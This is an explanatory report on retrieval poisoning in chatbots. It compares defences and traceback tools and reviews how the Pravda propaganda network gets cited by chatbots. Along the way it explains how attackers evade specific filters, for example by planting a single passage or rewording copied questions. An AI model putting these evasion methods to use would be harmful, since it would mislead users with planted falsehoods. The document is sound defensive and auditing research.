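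With one planted passage among ten, the researchers could certify that RobustRAG would correctly answer about 70% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of questions with short free-text answers. In tests with real attacks, it answered 51% to 72% of the short-answer questions correctly. The certified share is lower because it allows for the worst passage anyone could write. The certified share fell to zero when five of the ten passages were planted.

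The bicycle shop can't attach such a certificate to an answer it gives a customer. To calculate one, the researchers need the correct answer and a set of passages known to be clean, so certificates measure how well the method does on test questions. A certificate also holds only if the number of planted passages stays within an assumed limit, which RobustRAG can't enforce. Xiang and colleagues say that defending against attackers who can corrupt many passages would also require protecting the retrieval stage.

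### Finding the passage that disagrees

Isolation also makes it hard to answer questions that need more than one passage. If one passage names the lock that won a magazine's test and another lists where to buy that lock, neither is enough on its own to answer where to buy the winner. RAGSentinel (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to remove the planted passages and then lets the model read the rest together.

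The software runs a separate embedding model on the question alone, then on the question with each passage, and records how each passage changes the model's internal representation. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic. The remaining changes tend to be similar for clean passages and different for planted ones. The software then estimates the centre of these remaining changes using a method that a few outliers can't shift far, and gives the chatbot the passages whose changes are closest to that centre, at most five of the original ten.

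Quan and colleagues prove that this removes every planted passage if planted passages are a minority, the clean ones agree closely, and the embedding model represents the two kinds differently enough. An operator can't check the last two conditions without knowing which passages are planted. These conditions make the guarantee weaker than RobustRAG's, which holds for any planted text. In the team's own tests, once about four in ten passages were planted, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one, even though most passages were still clean.

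The main tests used one planted passage among ten, with the same three question collections as Zou's experiment and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of the attacks tested was Adversarial Decoding, which generates fluent passages without the odd strings of words that some optimised attacks produce. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model and collection. TrustRAG is an earlier defence that scores how trustworthy the passages are.

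| Defence | Correct without attack | Success, PoisonedRAG | Success, Adversarial Decoding | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 43% | 51% | 0.5 |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 16% | 15% | 3.1 |
| TrustRAG | 74% | 16% | 16% | 2.6 |
| RAGSentinel | 70% | 6% | 6% | 1.0 |

RAGSentinel stopped the most attacks and was the fastest of these three defences, but when there was no attack it lowered accuracy by an average of six points, with losses ranging from zero to 15. This isn't surprising, because the method always discards at least half of the passages, but the paper's description of the loss as "negligible" understates it. An organization that rarely faces attacks might reasonably prefer TrustRAG.

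Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how RAGSentinel works and chose their passages accordingly. On HotpotQA, the attackers' success rate rose only slightly, to 11%. But these attackers had no access to the embedding model. The default model is public, so an attacker who guessed which model the shop uses could test passages on it before planting them. The team did not test that case.

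### Looking for a suspicious group

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *GuardRAG* that passages written to support the same false answer will resemble each other more than clean passages do. In 896 of the 900 cases they examined, the planted passages were on average closer to each other than to the clean ones.

GuardRAG doubles the number of retrieved passages from five to ten and removes duplicates, including near-copies that exact hashing would miss. It then groups the rest by similarity. Each group of three or more gets a score that rises with its size, its relevance to the question and the similarity of its members. GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score and gives everything else to the model.

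The team tested GuardRAG with five planted passages per question and six models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5. With GuardRAG in place, the simpler version of PoisonedRAG succeeded an average of 4% of the time on HotpotQA, 1% on Natural Questions and 8% on MS-MARCO. GuardRAG removed at least 95% of the planted passages and between 3% and 10% of the clean ones. It did worse against passages optimised for the retriever, which succeeded 16% of the time on MS-MARCO. It needs no extra calls to the chatbot, so it should add little overhead.

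A lock maker who plants only one or two passages would escape the method, because it never removes a group that small. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes such an attack, CorruptRAG, which plants one passage per question and, according to the paper, outperforms earlier attacks. In Quan's tests without a defence, a single planted passage among ten succeeded about half the time.

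GuardRAG could also make the opposite error and remove clean passages because they agree. If four independent reviews recommend the same strong lock in similar words, they too form a large, relevant and compact group. GuardRAG limits how loosely it groups passages to reduce this risk, and the low share of clean passages it removed suggests that this mostly works on encyclopedia text. It might work less well on product pages that copy the manufacturer's description.

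An attacker who plants many passages can defeat a voting method, but GuardRAG may detect the passages as a group. A single planted passage avoids GuardRAG but can be outvoted. Using both defenses might therefore make it harder for an attacker to choose how many passages to plant, though each would also remove some useful text.

### Three filters in a row

The first filter in TRIS computes new embeddings with a different model from the retriever's, sorts the passages into three groups and keeps the largest group. The second rejects passages whose first 20 tokens largely repeat the question. The third rejects passages that clearly contradict the answer a language model gives from memory. By default, TRIS uses the third filter only when the first two give different results.

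In their own tests with 50 retrieved passages, five of them planted, Bin Munir and colleagues reduced attack success from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. With their defense, accuracy under attack was 2, 16 and 6 points lower, respectively, than an undefended system's accuracy with no attack. The first two filters added about 12 milliseconds per question.

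Much of this success depends on the attacker copying the question. When the team reworded the copied question in the planted passages, the system still retrieved them, but the second filter caught almost none, and attack success on Natural Questions rose to 32%. Running the third filter on every question cut this to 15% and improved accuracy by 18 points, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question, too long a delay for most customer chats.

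The third filter can reject true information that is newer than the model's training data, just as the knowledge graph that lacked the new painkiller could. TRIS tries to avoid this by keeping passages that give evidence of a genuine update and passages it can't judge. But an attacker can also present a false claim as an update. Zou's experiment included a planted passage with the false news that Tim Cook had left Apple to run OpenAI.

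Each of the three filters can work when only one passage is planted, so TRIS is less vulnerable to single-passage attacks than GuardRAG. However, its main results come from tests with five planted passages, and don't show how well it would do against one fluent passage that avoids copying the question.

### Comparisons by other teams

The results for RAGSentinel, GuardRAG and TRIS come from the teams that designed them. RobustRAG's results have some outside support, because Quan and colleagues tested it as a competing defence. On Natural Questions with the model Mistral-7B, they found that one PoisonedRAG passage succeeded 40% of the time without a defence and 11% with RobustRAG. Xiang's own figures were 37% and 12%. The close match is reassuring, especially because Xiang's team retrieved passages through Google and Quan's used a different retriever.

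RobustRAG showed larger drawbacks in outside tests. In Quan's comparison, it took about six times as long as an undefended system. Its accuracy on HotpotQA, where many questions require facts from two passages, fell by 16 to 21 points even without an attack. Xiang and colleagues had tested only questions that one passage could answer, and left questions that need several passages to future work.

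Bin Munir and colleagues also tested RobustRAG on HotpotQA and got an attack success rate of 1% but an accuracy of only 5%. This is weak evidence about the original method because, as they acknowledge, they used a simplified keyword extractor and a strict setting for combining answers.

TrustRAG appears in both comparisons. Bin Munir and colleagues tested it with its optional language-model check switched off. It did about as well as TRIS on Natural Questions (2% attack success compared with 3%) and slightly better on HotpotQA (11% compared with 14%), but much worse on MS-MARCO (20% compared with 4%). A team has a reason to tune its own defence more carefully than the others it tests, so these comparisons are better evidence when a competitor does well.

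### Attacks on questions nobody has asked yet

In all these tests, the attacker chose specific questions in advance. A real lock maker would probably want to influence every conversation about his brand. According to Xu and colleagues, 31 of the 64 attack papers in their survey target unknown future questions or the contents of the index as a whole, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers address such attacks. RobustRAG and the newer filters can examine the passages retrieved for each question. But they process each question separately, so they wouldn't detect that the same planted page keeps appearing. Detecting that requires monitoring the index over time.

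Records of origin could also make voting harder to manipulate. If the shop's index records each passage's source, the system can give each website one vote, no matter how many pages it retrieves from that site. A lock maker who plants five pages on one site would then have one vote instead of five. He could buy four more domains, but he would also have to get the shop to crawl them, and the shop could quarantine pages from new domains.

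## Tracing a false answer to an indexed document and removing it

A planted passage that gets past the filters stays in the index until someone finds it. Suppose a customer tells the bicycle shop that its assistant recommended a lock for a high-theft city, and a thief then opened it with a ballpoint pen. The shop has to use the question and the false answer to find the passages responsible, possibly among millions, and remove them so that they don't come back.

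This is easier than tracing a trained model's mistake, because the system will usually retrieve the same passages again if someone repeats the question.

### Judging passages one at a time

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a tool that starts from a report like this one. The description below assumes the assistant normally reads five passages per question.

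1. It searches the index with the customer's question and takes the five closest passages.
2. It gives each passage separately to a language model, together with the question and the reported answer. The model has to judge whether the passage tries to induce that answer, whether or not the answer is true.
3. It removes the passages that the model judges responsible and counts the others as clean.
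4. It searches again. New passages move up to fill the gaps, and the model judges those too.
5. It stops when it has five clean passages.

The repeated searches are necessary because an attacker may plant more passages than the assistant reads at once. If the lock maker planted eight and the shop deleted only the top five, the other three would move up and could produce the same answer.

The team tested RAGForensics on the three question collections from Zou's experiment, using two versions of PoisonedRAG and an attack that plants instructions for the model. For each combination of collection and attack, they collected 50 questions that the system had answered falsely. The tool found at least 96.8% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. Because each trace ends with five clean passages, a false-alarm rate of 2% would wrongly remove about one passage for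 every ten reports. A simpler method, asking the assistant which passages it had used, missed 17% to 33% of the PoisonedRAG passages.

Removing the planted passages usually stopped the false answer but often didn't restore the correct one. On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, no attacks succeeded after the removal, but the system correctly answered only 52% to 56% of questions from Natural Questions and 80% to 84% from MS-MARCO. On HotpotQA, 6% to 12% of attacks still succeeded, and the system answered 40% to 54% of questions correctly.

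To improve accuracy, the team added a correct passage for each question, wrapped it in a special marker and told the assistant to prefer marked passages. Accuracy rose to 96–100%, which isn't surprising, since the index now contained a preferred answer to every test question. An attacker who learned the marker could add it to their own passages, so the shop would have to strip it from all incoming text.

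### Scoring passages by their effect

A language model that judges a planted passage can also be misled by instructions in it. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, tested RAGForensics against four attacks that make the assistant refuse to answer. The tool missed 54% to 87% of the planted passages on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Across five collections, these attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time after the team removed everything the tool found. RAGForensics had resisted the misleading text its designers tried in the first paper, so those earlier tests were apparently too easy.

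The team's newer tool, RAGOrigin, measures each passage's effect instead of using a model to judge whether it is poisoned. It relies on Zou's two conditions for a successful attack: the passage must be retrieved, and it must lead the model to generate the attacker's answer.

RAGOrigin first sets how far down the ranking to look. It has the assistant answer the question from passages 1 to 5 alone, then from passages 6 to 10, and so on, stopping once half of the groups tested so far don't produce the false answer. Suppose four of the lock maker's five passages are in the first group and the fifth is in the second, where honest passages outweigh it. The assistant then recommends his lock from the first group but not from the second, so RAGOrigin examines ten passages.

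The tool then gives each of these passages three scores. The first is the similarity between the passage's embedding and the question's. The other two measure how well a small language model, given the passage, predicts the words of the question and how much probability it assigns to the reported answer. To make the scores comparable, the tool converts each to standard deviations above or below the average, then takes the mean of the three. The table shows invented scores for four of the ten passages.

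| Passage | Similarity to question | Predicts question | Predicts false answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, ranked high | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Planted, ranked lower | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Honest lock review | 1.0 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Shop's opening hours | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

The honest review is closer to the question than one of the planted passages, so similarity alone would rank those two in the wrong order, but the mean score separates them. Finally, a clustering program splits the passages into two groups by mean score, and the tool flags the higher-scoring group. The shop therefore doesn't have to choose a threshold or guess how many passages the attacker planted.

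In the main tests, with five collections and nine attacks, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean passages and missed fewer than 1% of planted ones. Once the flagged passages were removed, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time. RAGOrigin worked almost as well when the user worded the question differently from the attacker. A scoring model with half a billion parameters did nearly as well as the default, which has 8 billion.

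A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in fees for the outside language model. That figure excludes the cost of the machine, but an organisation that traces a few complaints a day could use a much slower one.

The clustering step always produces a group with higher scores, even if nobody planted a poisoned passage. RAGOrigin can therefore identify the passages most likely to be responsible after an attack, but its scores don't establish that an attack happened.

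### Looking for the false answer before anyone reports it

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to detect the attack before the assistant replies. Their method, TRACE, which they describe in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, appeared in June 2026. It measures how strongly each token in a retrieved passage affects the model:

influence(*x*ᵢ) = ‖∇ log *P*(*y* | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)‖

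Here *x*ᵢ is the embedding of token *i*, and *y* is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". The symbol ∇ is the gradient with respect to *x*ᵢ, and the bars denote its length. A large value means a small change to this token would noticeably change how likely the model is to begin its reply with that phrase.

TRACE lists the five most influential tokens in each passage, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps any phrase that appears in at least four of the five passages. It then repeats the calculation with that phrase in place of "Yes, the answer is:". It raises an alarm if influential words recur in at least three passages this time.

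The lock maker's passages must all promote the same lock, so the lock's name is likely to recur in them. At the most sensitive setting tested, the words TRACE found included part of the attacker's answer in about 90% of cases on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and in over 70% on HotpotQA.

With the balanced setting described above, TRACE detected 88% of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean questions, averaged over three models. Other settings raised detection above 90% for nearly all models or reduced false alarms below 10%, but none did both on average. If one question in 1,000 retrieved planted passages, 100,000 questions would produce 88 correct alarms and about 13,100 false ones. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE only as a first screen.

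TRACE is particularly prone to false alarms when clean passages agree. It raised a false alarm in 39% of tests on 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer. It can also miss an attacker who plants a single passage, because nothing recurs across passages.

| | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a reported answer | yes | yes | no |
| Main tests | 3 collections, 3 attacks | 5 collections, 9 attacks | 3 collections, 1 attack |
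| Poison detected | 97–100% of passages | over 99% of passages | 88% of attacked questions |
| False alarms | 0.4–2.7% of clean passages | 0–3% of clean passages | 13% of clean questions |
| Seconds per question | 5–17 | about 2 | 1–9 |

The times were measured on different machines, except that Chen and colleagues timed both TRACE and their own version of RAGForensics. TRACE was faster with all three models they compared. However, it requires the model's gradients, so it can't be used with a closed model accessed over the internet.

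TRACE could still help with tracing, because RAGForensics and RAGOrigin both need the false answer, and TRACE can often supply it before any customer complains. None of these studies tested that combination.

### Recording the evidence in advance

All three methods examine passages that the index holds at the time of the search. If the lock maker changed his page back after a week and the crawler fetched the new version, a later trace would find only harmless text. The shop can avoid this by keeping a record for every passage from the day it enters the index.

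| Field | What it contains | Use after a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Source | web address, or the name of the uploaded file | finding other passages from the same place |
| Time of capture | when the crawler or employee added it | finding the index versions that contain it |
| Hash | fingerprints of the passage and the whole page | finding exact copies and later changes |
| Signer | the account that added it | finding everything else from that account |

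The shop's own crawler signs each page it saves. The signature works as it does for a dataset and proves what the crawler saved, but not who wrote the page.

The shop should also save a signed record for every answer, with the question, the model version and the hashes of the passages in the prompt. When a customer complains about an answer, the shop can look up the five passages in that prompt and run RAGForensics or RAGOrigin on those first. It can also use the records to list every answer whose prompt included a bad passage.

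Two proposals from 2025 build provenance into the system. According to Xu and colleagues, *Proof-Carrying Answers*, a protocol by Shivani Shukla and Himanshu Joshi, binds cryptographic provenance to the path from evidence to answer. This can let a customer check that the answer and the listed passages haven't changed since the shop signed them, but it can't establish that the passages are true or that the answer follows from them. Proving that the model read the passages would require something more, such as the trusted hardware that Atlas uses for training pipelines.

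According to Xu and colleagues, *D-RAG*, by Tessa Andersen and colleagues, decentralises provenance and access control and uses a blockchain, a record that many parties hold copies of. Unlike an ordinary database, a blockchain makes it hard for a single operator to rewrite a document's history without the others noticing. But if the lock maker has permission to add documents, his false review gets a record as complete as anyone else's.

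Xu's survey includes four works on protecting and repairing the index (these proposals, together with RAGForensics and *Who Taught the Lie?*) and 64 mainly about attacks. These counts come from a selection of the literature. Experts chose most of the survey's 135 works from 552 eligible ones, partly for variety, and the search ended on 30 April 2026. But the selection is unlikely to explain all of such a large imbalance. Xu and colleagues recommend that new defences look at provenance, behaviour across many questions, or what causes an answer.

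### Removing one signed entry

Deleting the flagged passages may be enough to stop the false answer, but a shop with good records can do more. Suppose the customer complains on 20 September, and the trace leads to one passage that the crawler captured from a review site on 3 September. The passage has a valid signature from the crawler and matches its hash.

1. **Block the entry.** The shop makes the passage unavailable to the retriever at once and moves a copy, with its record, to separate storage as evidence. It also blocks the page's address. Blocking only the hash wouldn't be enough, because the crawler would accept the page again if the owner changed a single word.
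2. **Find related entries.** The shop searches its records for everything from the same site, uploader and import job. It quarantines these passages until someone has examined them. It also searches by embedding for reworded copies on other sites, which have different hashes and sources.
3. **Purge the copies.** The passage may survive in backup indexes, in summaries that software made from it, or in an assistant's stored memory of earlier conversations. The shop deletes cached answers that used the passage, since otherwise the assistant could keep repeating the false advice without searching the index at all. From the answer log, it can also identify the customers who received that advice.
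4. **Rebuild from the last good version.** If the earliest suspect passage dates from 3 September, the shop starts with the index of 2 September and checks it against its signed manifest. Then it adds the later documents again, except for those in quarantine. Going back only to the day before the complaint would restore the poison along with everything else.
5. **Retest the question.** The shop asks the customer's question again, in several wordings, along with other questions about the same lock. It also asks the model without any passages. If the false answer appears even then, the model may have learned it in training.
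6. **Sign the new version.** The new manifest replaces the old one, and the shop records who removed what and why. Passages that turn out to be harmless go back into the index in a later version.

The fourth step, the rebuild, takes the most work, and a small shop might skip it when the records clearly show that only one passage was bad. It is more useful when an intruder has used an employee's account for weeks, because the shop can't be sure it has found every change.

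The old versions also need protection. If the same account can alter both the live index and its backups, an intruder who controls it can poison the version the shop would restore. The signing key should therefore belong to a different account from the one that adds documents.

### If the index keeps no versions

Many of these steps fail if each new crawl overwrites the old passages. The shop can still block the passage it has found, but it has no clean index to restore and must find the other planted passages one by one. If it deletes a passage by mistake, it can recover the text only if the original source still has it.

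If the page has changed since the customer's question, the shop also loses the evidence of what the assistant read. Without capture times, nobody can tell how long the false advice was available or which customers may have received it.

Rebuilding the index from scratch is possible, but the crawler would fetch whatever the websites contain now. If the false review is still online, the crawler would index it again. The new index would also lack any legitimate pages that have since disappeared.

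Full copies of a large index can take up a lot of space. Keeping the original documents, a signed list of those present on each date and the version of the embedding model takes less space. Software can recompute the embeddings from these, although rebuilding the index then takes longer. Documents that stay unchanged across versions need to be stored only once.

### Unnoticed errors, honest mistakes and false complaints

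The experiments with RAGForensics and RAGOrigin began with answers that the researchers already knew to be false, so the high detection rates apply only to attacks that somebody reports. A customer who was advised to buy the wrong lock may not discover the error until the bicycle is stolen, and even then may not connect the theft with the assistant's advice. Customers will probably complain sooner about an assistant that suddenly refuses to answer than about one that confidently recommends the wrong lock.

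A reported error may also have a cause other than an attack. To identify answers that are wrong because the model itself learned something false, Zhang and colleagues propose removing the passages that RAGForensics flagged and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same, they conclude that the error didn't come from an attack. That could be wrong if the trace missed some of the planted passages, so the shop should also run the question without retrieval.

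The test doesn't distinguish poison from honest mistakes in the index. Suppose a magazine praised the lock before anyone knew about the ballpoint pen. Its review pushes the model towards the same false answer as a planted one, and the answer changes when the shop removes it. Removing the review is right in both cases, but quarantining everything else from the magazine would exclude a good source because of one outdated article.

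The provenance record can help a person decide whether a false review was planted or was an honest mistake. A review of a lock published years before the lock's weakness became known is probably honest, while five similar reviews that appeared on new domains in the same week are suspicious. Neither pattern is proof, since an attacker can buy an old website, and honest reviewers sometimes all write about a lock in the week of its release.

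Attackers can also file false complaints. A rival manufacturer, for example, could report a correct recommendation of a strong lock as false. RAGForensics instructs its judging model to ignore whether the answer is true, so it would probably flag the honest reviews that support the recommendation. Zhang and colleagues assume for RAGOrigin that users report errors honestly. A shop open to the public can't assume that, so someone should check that the answer is wrong before starting a trace.

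## The Pravda network: propaganda sites that chatbots cite

In the experiments on retrieval, researchers planted false passages in their own copies of an index. The best-known case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites named after the Russian word for "truth". Chatbots that search the web before answering have cited its articles. Researchers disagree about how often chatbots do this and whether the network's operators planned it.

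### Millions of articles and few readers

VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, published the first public description of the network in *Portal Kombat* (2024). It found at least 193 sites that only repost and translate material from Russian state media, Telegram channels and other pro-Kremlin sources. VIGINUM traced the network to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb's owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, in July 2025, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

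The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) examined 108 new domains and subdomains. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* puts the total at 182, aimed at at least 74 countries and regions and at speakers of 12 common languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reports 150 sites in dozens of languages in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Its total may differ because it counted subdomains differently.

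The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 20,273 articles every two days, or more than 3.6 million a year. Output may have fallen since then. The German broadcaster NDR found that the network's German site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, an average of about 730 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026.

Very few people read the Pravda network's sites. One English-language site had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the network's accounts on X had an average of 23 followers. Some of the sites' readers now come from chatbots. In the last quarter of 2025, Claude accounted for nearly 10% of referrals to News Pravda from other services, according to 24 Канал's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*.

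### Whether the sites are meant for crawlers

The American Sunlight Project suspected that the operators were writing for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Its evidence was that the sites published an enormous amount, lacked human readers and were awkward for a person to use. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, provided a possible motive in January 2025, when he told a meeting there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

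NewsGuard says it has "confirmed" this purpose, but its tests of chatbots' answers can't show why somebody built the sites. Dougan's remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not that TigerWeb was acting on it. The sites' low readership could also mean that the propaganda failed, and the search optimisation VIGINUM observed is a normal way to attract human readers. The network turned to the war the day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared. *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), gives more ordinary aims: reaching a wider audience and getting round sanctions.

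The operators may well have built the sites for human readers and later seen the value of reaching chatbots, since the same automated sites serve both purposes. Whether the network counts as deliberate data poisoning depends on what the operators intended, but a chatbot that repeats a false article misleads its user regardless.

### Two audits with very different results

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in a third of their answers. That October, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reported a rate of 5%.

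| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | published 6 March 2025 | tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10, including ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Meta AI | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each in a neutral, a leading and a malign version | 13 yes-or-no questions, each asked 4 times in 2 countries |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as a failure | repeating the claim, even with a warning to be cautious | confirming the claim |
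| Failures | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers linking to Pravda | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The audits' results differ much less on links to Pravda than on false answers. At least 95 of NewsGuard's 151 false answers contained no link to the network. Some of these came from two chatbots that don't cite sources, but chatbots could also have found the same claims in the outlets that Pravda copies. In the later audit, Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to Pravda. The share of false answers is therefore a poor measure of the network's own influence. NewsGuard's data contain links to 92 different articles, far too few to support its statement that 3.6 million articles are "now incorporated" in chatbots' outputs.

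The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the gap. In its leading prompts, NewsGuard assumed that the claim was true and asked for details. In its malign prompts, it asked for misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had. Alyukov's team asked whether Zelensky had banned it and demanded a yes or no.

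NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for the three versions, so all 151 false answers could in theory have come from the 300 leading and malign prompts, though its examples suggest that some did not. Four chatbots repeated a false claim when asked, in fairly neutral terms, whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump.

Scoring probably matters less. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links in the later audit, ten described the claim as unverified and ten presented conflicting reports. Counting all twenty as failures would raise the failure rate only from 5% to 10%, though some answers without Pravda links may have been equally vague. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of mixing up repeated claims with flagged ones, which is only partly fair because NewsGuard had a separate category for answers that refuted the claim.

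Timing may also have helped. One of the network's articles about the effigy is dated 20 February 2025, so fact-checkers had two months to respond before Alyukov's test. In an informal retest that November, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Copilot called the effigy and Truth Social claims false and linked to fact-checkers. NewsGuard's audit also included six chatbots that the later audit did not, and because NewsGuard didn't name the chatbots in its results, nobody can work out how much difference those six made.

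### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, topics on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing. None of the 96 answers to broad questions, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, linked to Pravda, but 20 of the 160 answers to questions modelled on obscure Pravda stories did. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links, and on three questions it linked to the network every time. As in the PoisonedRAG experiments, the system must first retrieve the false text, which is more likely when nobody else has written about the subject.

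Alyukov's team presents data voids as an alternative to deliberate manipulation, but the two can work together. Inventing a story also creates a gap, because reliable outlets don't normally report that something hasn't happened. The team replies that a network trying to exploit gaps would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies everything. That is reasonable evidence against careful targeting, but a network that copies everything will also cover the obscure topics, with almost no extra effort. Riddle likewise argues that the two audits are compatible, and NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, also blames missing coverage in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*.

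Newer models still have this weakness. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims and repeated the claim in about 70% of them, counting answers that named the source and warned the reader. Of the answers that repeated the claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true, or about 20% and 34% of each model's 128 answers. The test deliberately used questions on poorly covered topics, so ordinary users should see much lower rates.

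One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it hadn't. In one of eight attempts, Mistral answered yes without caveat, and in another it said there was no evidence. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found only Russian state media reporting it.

### Fetched by search or learned in training

A link to a Pravda article is good evidence that the chatbot fetched it by live search. A recent publication date is further evidence, since an article from 20 February 2025 can hardly have been in the training data of chatbots that NewsGuard had finished testing by 6 March. But a missing link doesn't rule out a search. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so counting links misses some of the pages that influenced its answers.

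It is much harder to show that a model learned something from the network in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl's archive held 37 articles from the English Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site's sitemap, a list of its pages, makes them easy for crawlers to collect.

The researchers then gave the opening of an article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, which Meta has not trained to act as an assistant, and let the model continue the text. The model reproduced an RT article about alleged American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The researchers couldn't run a useful test on Pravda because the model's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

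DFRLab concludes that Russian and Chinese propaganda has already compromised training data. The RT result supports this, but the evidence on Pravda shows only that its articles are in Common Crawl, an archive from which developers choose training data. Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but the model reproduced none of the text the researchers tried. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising the wording.

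DFRLab also cites the backdoor that Souly's team planted with 250 documents. The experiment with 2,000 false vaccine articles is a closer comparison, because training data also contains accurate text that contradicts false claims about Ukraine, as it does for vaccines. That experiment suggests that 40,000 articles could have some effect if they got through the filters, particularly on subjects or in languages with little other text.

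Testing a model with web search switched off isolates what it already knows. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes an Estonian benchmark that does this in English, Estonian and Russian, and that ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first. But a bad score doesn't show that Pravda is the cause. For example, 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне* describes an audit in which Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, repeated Kremlin narratives in six of seven answers in Russian. Alice was also filmed writing an accurate answer about the Bucha massacre and then replacing it with a refusal, which looks like censorship by its operator.

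### What a domain list catches

The simplest defence is to block the network's sites. GDI tested this with Claude, using a blocklist of 191 sites. The blocklist reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But Claude agreed with the claim in 10 answers without the blocklist and 13 with it, so the test showed no benefit for accuracy, though the sample is too small to rule one out.

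One likely explanation is that the same claims were available elsewhere. NewsGuard points out that a chatbot that can't read Pravda may still find the original claims in Russian state media. Reposts on respectable sites are harder to block. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports links to Pravda on Wikipedia, which chatbot operators would not block.

Lists also become outdated, and VIGINUM's list from early 2024 would have missed domains added later. Blocking all of news-pravda.com would cover new subdomains such as nato.news-pravda.com, but not sites on new domains. Quarantining unfamiliar domains would cover those too, but would also delay legitimate new sites.

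In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) combined domain blocklists with a topic filter to prepare training data for a model in 34 European languages. After removing the blocklisted sites, they still found propaganda in the Russian text. They then sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups with keywords about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The filter should catch reposts on unlisted sites, but it also deletes accurate reporting about the war, including reporting by Russian critics of the war. It doesn't cover Pravda's translations into other languages.

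NewsGuard reports that adding two of its datasets to commercial models "completely eliminated" false claims on a set of prompts about Russian influence operations, but it sells this kind of data and ran the test itself. Even if the result holds, a catalogue of false claims can't be used to detect claims that haven't been added to it. Fact screening against a medical database had the same limitation.

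### Signatures and agreement between sites

If Pravda's sites signed their articles, the signatures would be valid but would only confirm that those sites had published them. Signatures would be more useful against sites that imitate a real newspaper, because the imitator couldn't sign in that newspaper's name.

Requiring agreement across sites works badly here because one operator controls so many of them. In NewsGuard's test, one chatbot cited three articles in support of the Truth Social claim, all from the network's site about Trump. Counting each site only once would reduce those three articles to one source, but the operator could still publish the claim on 150 sites.

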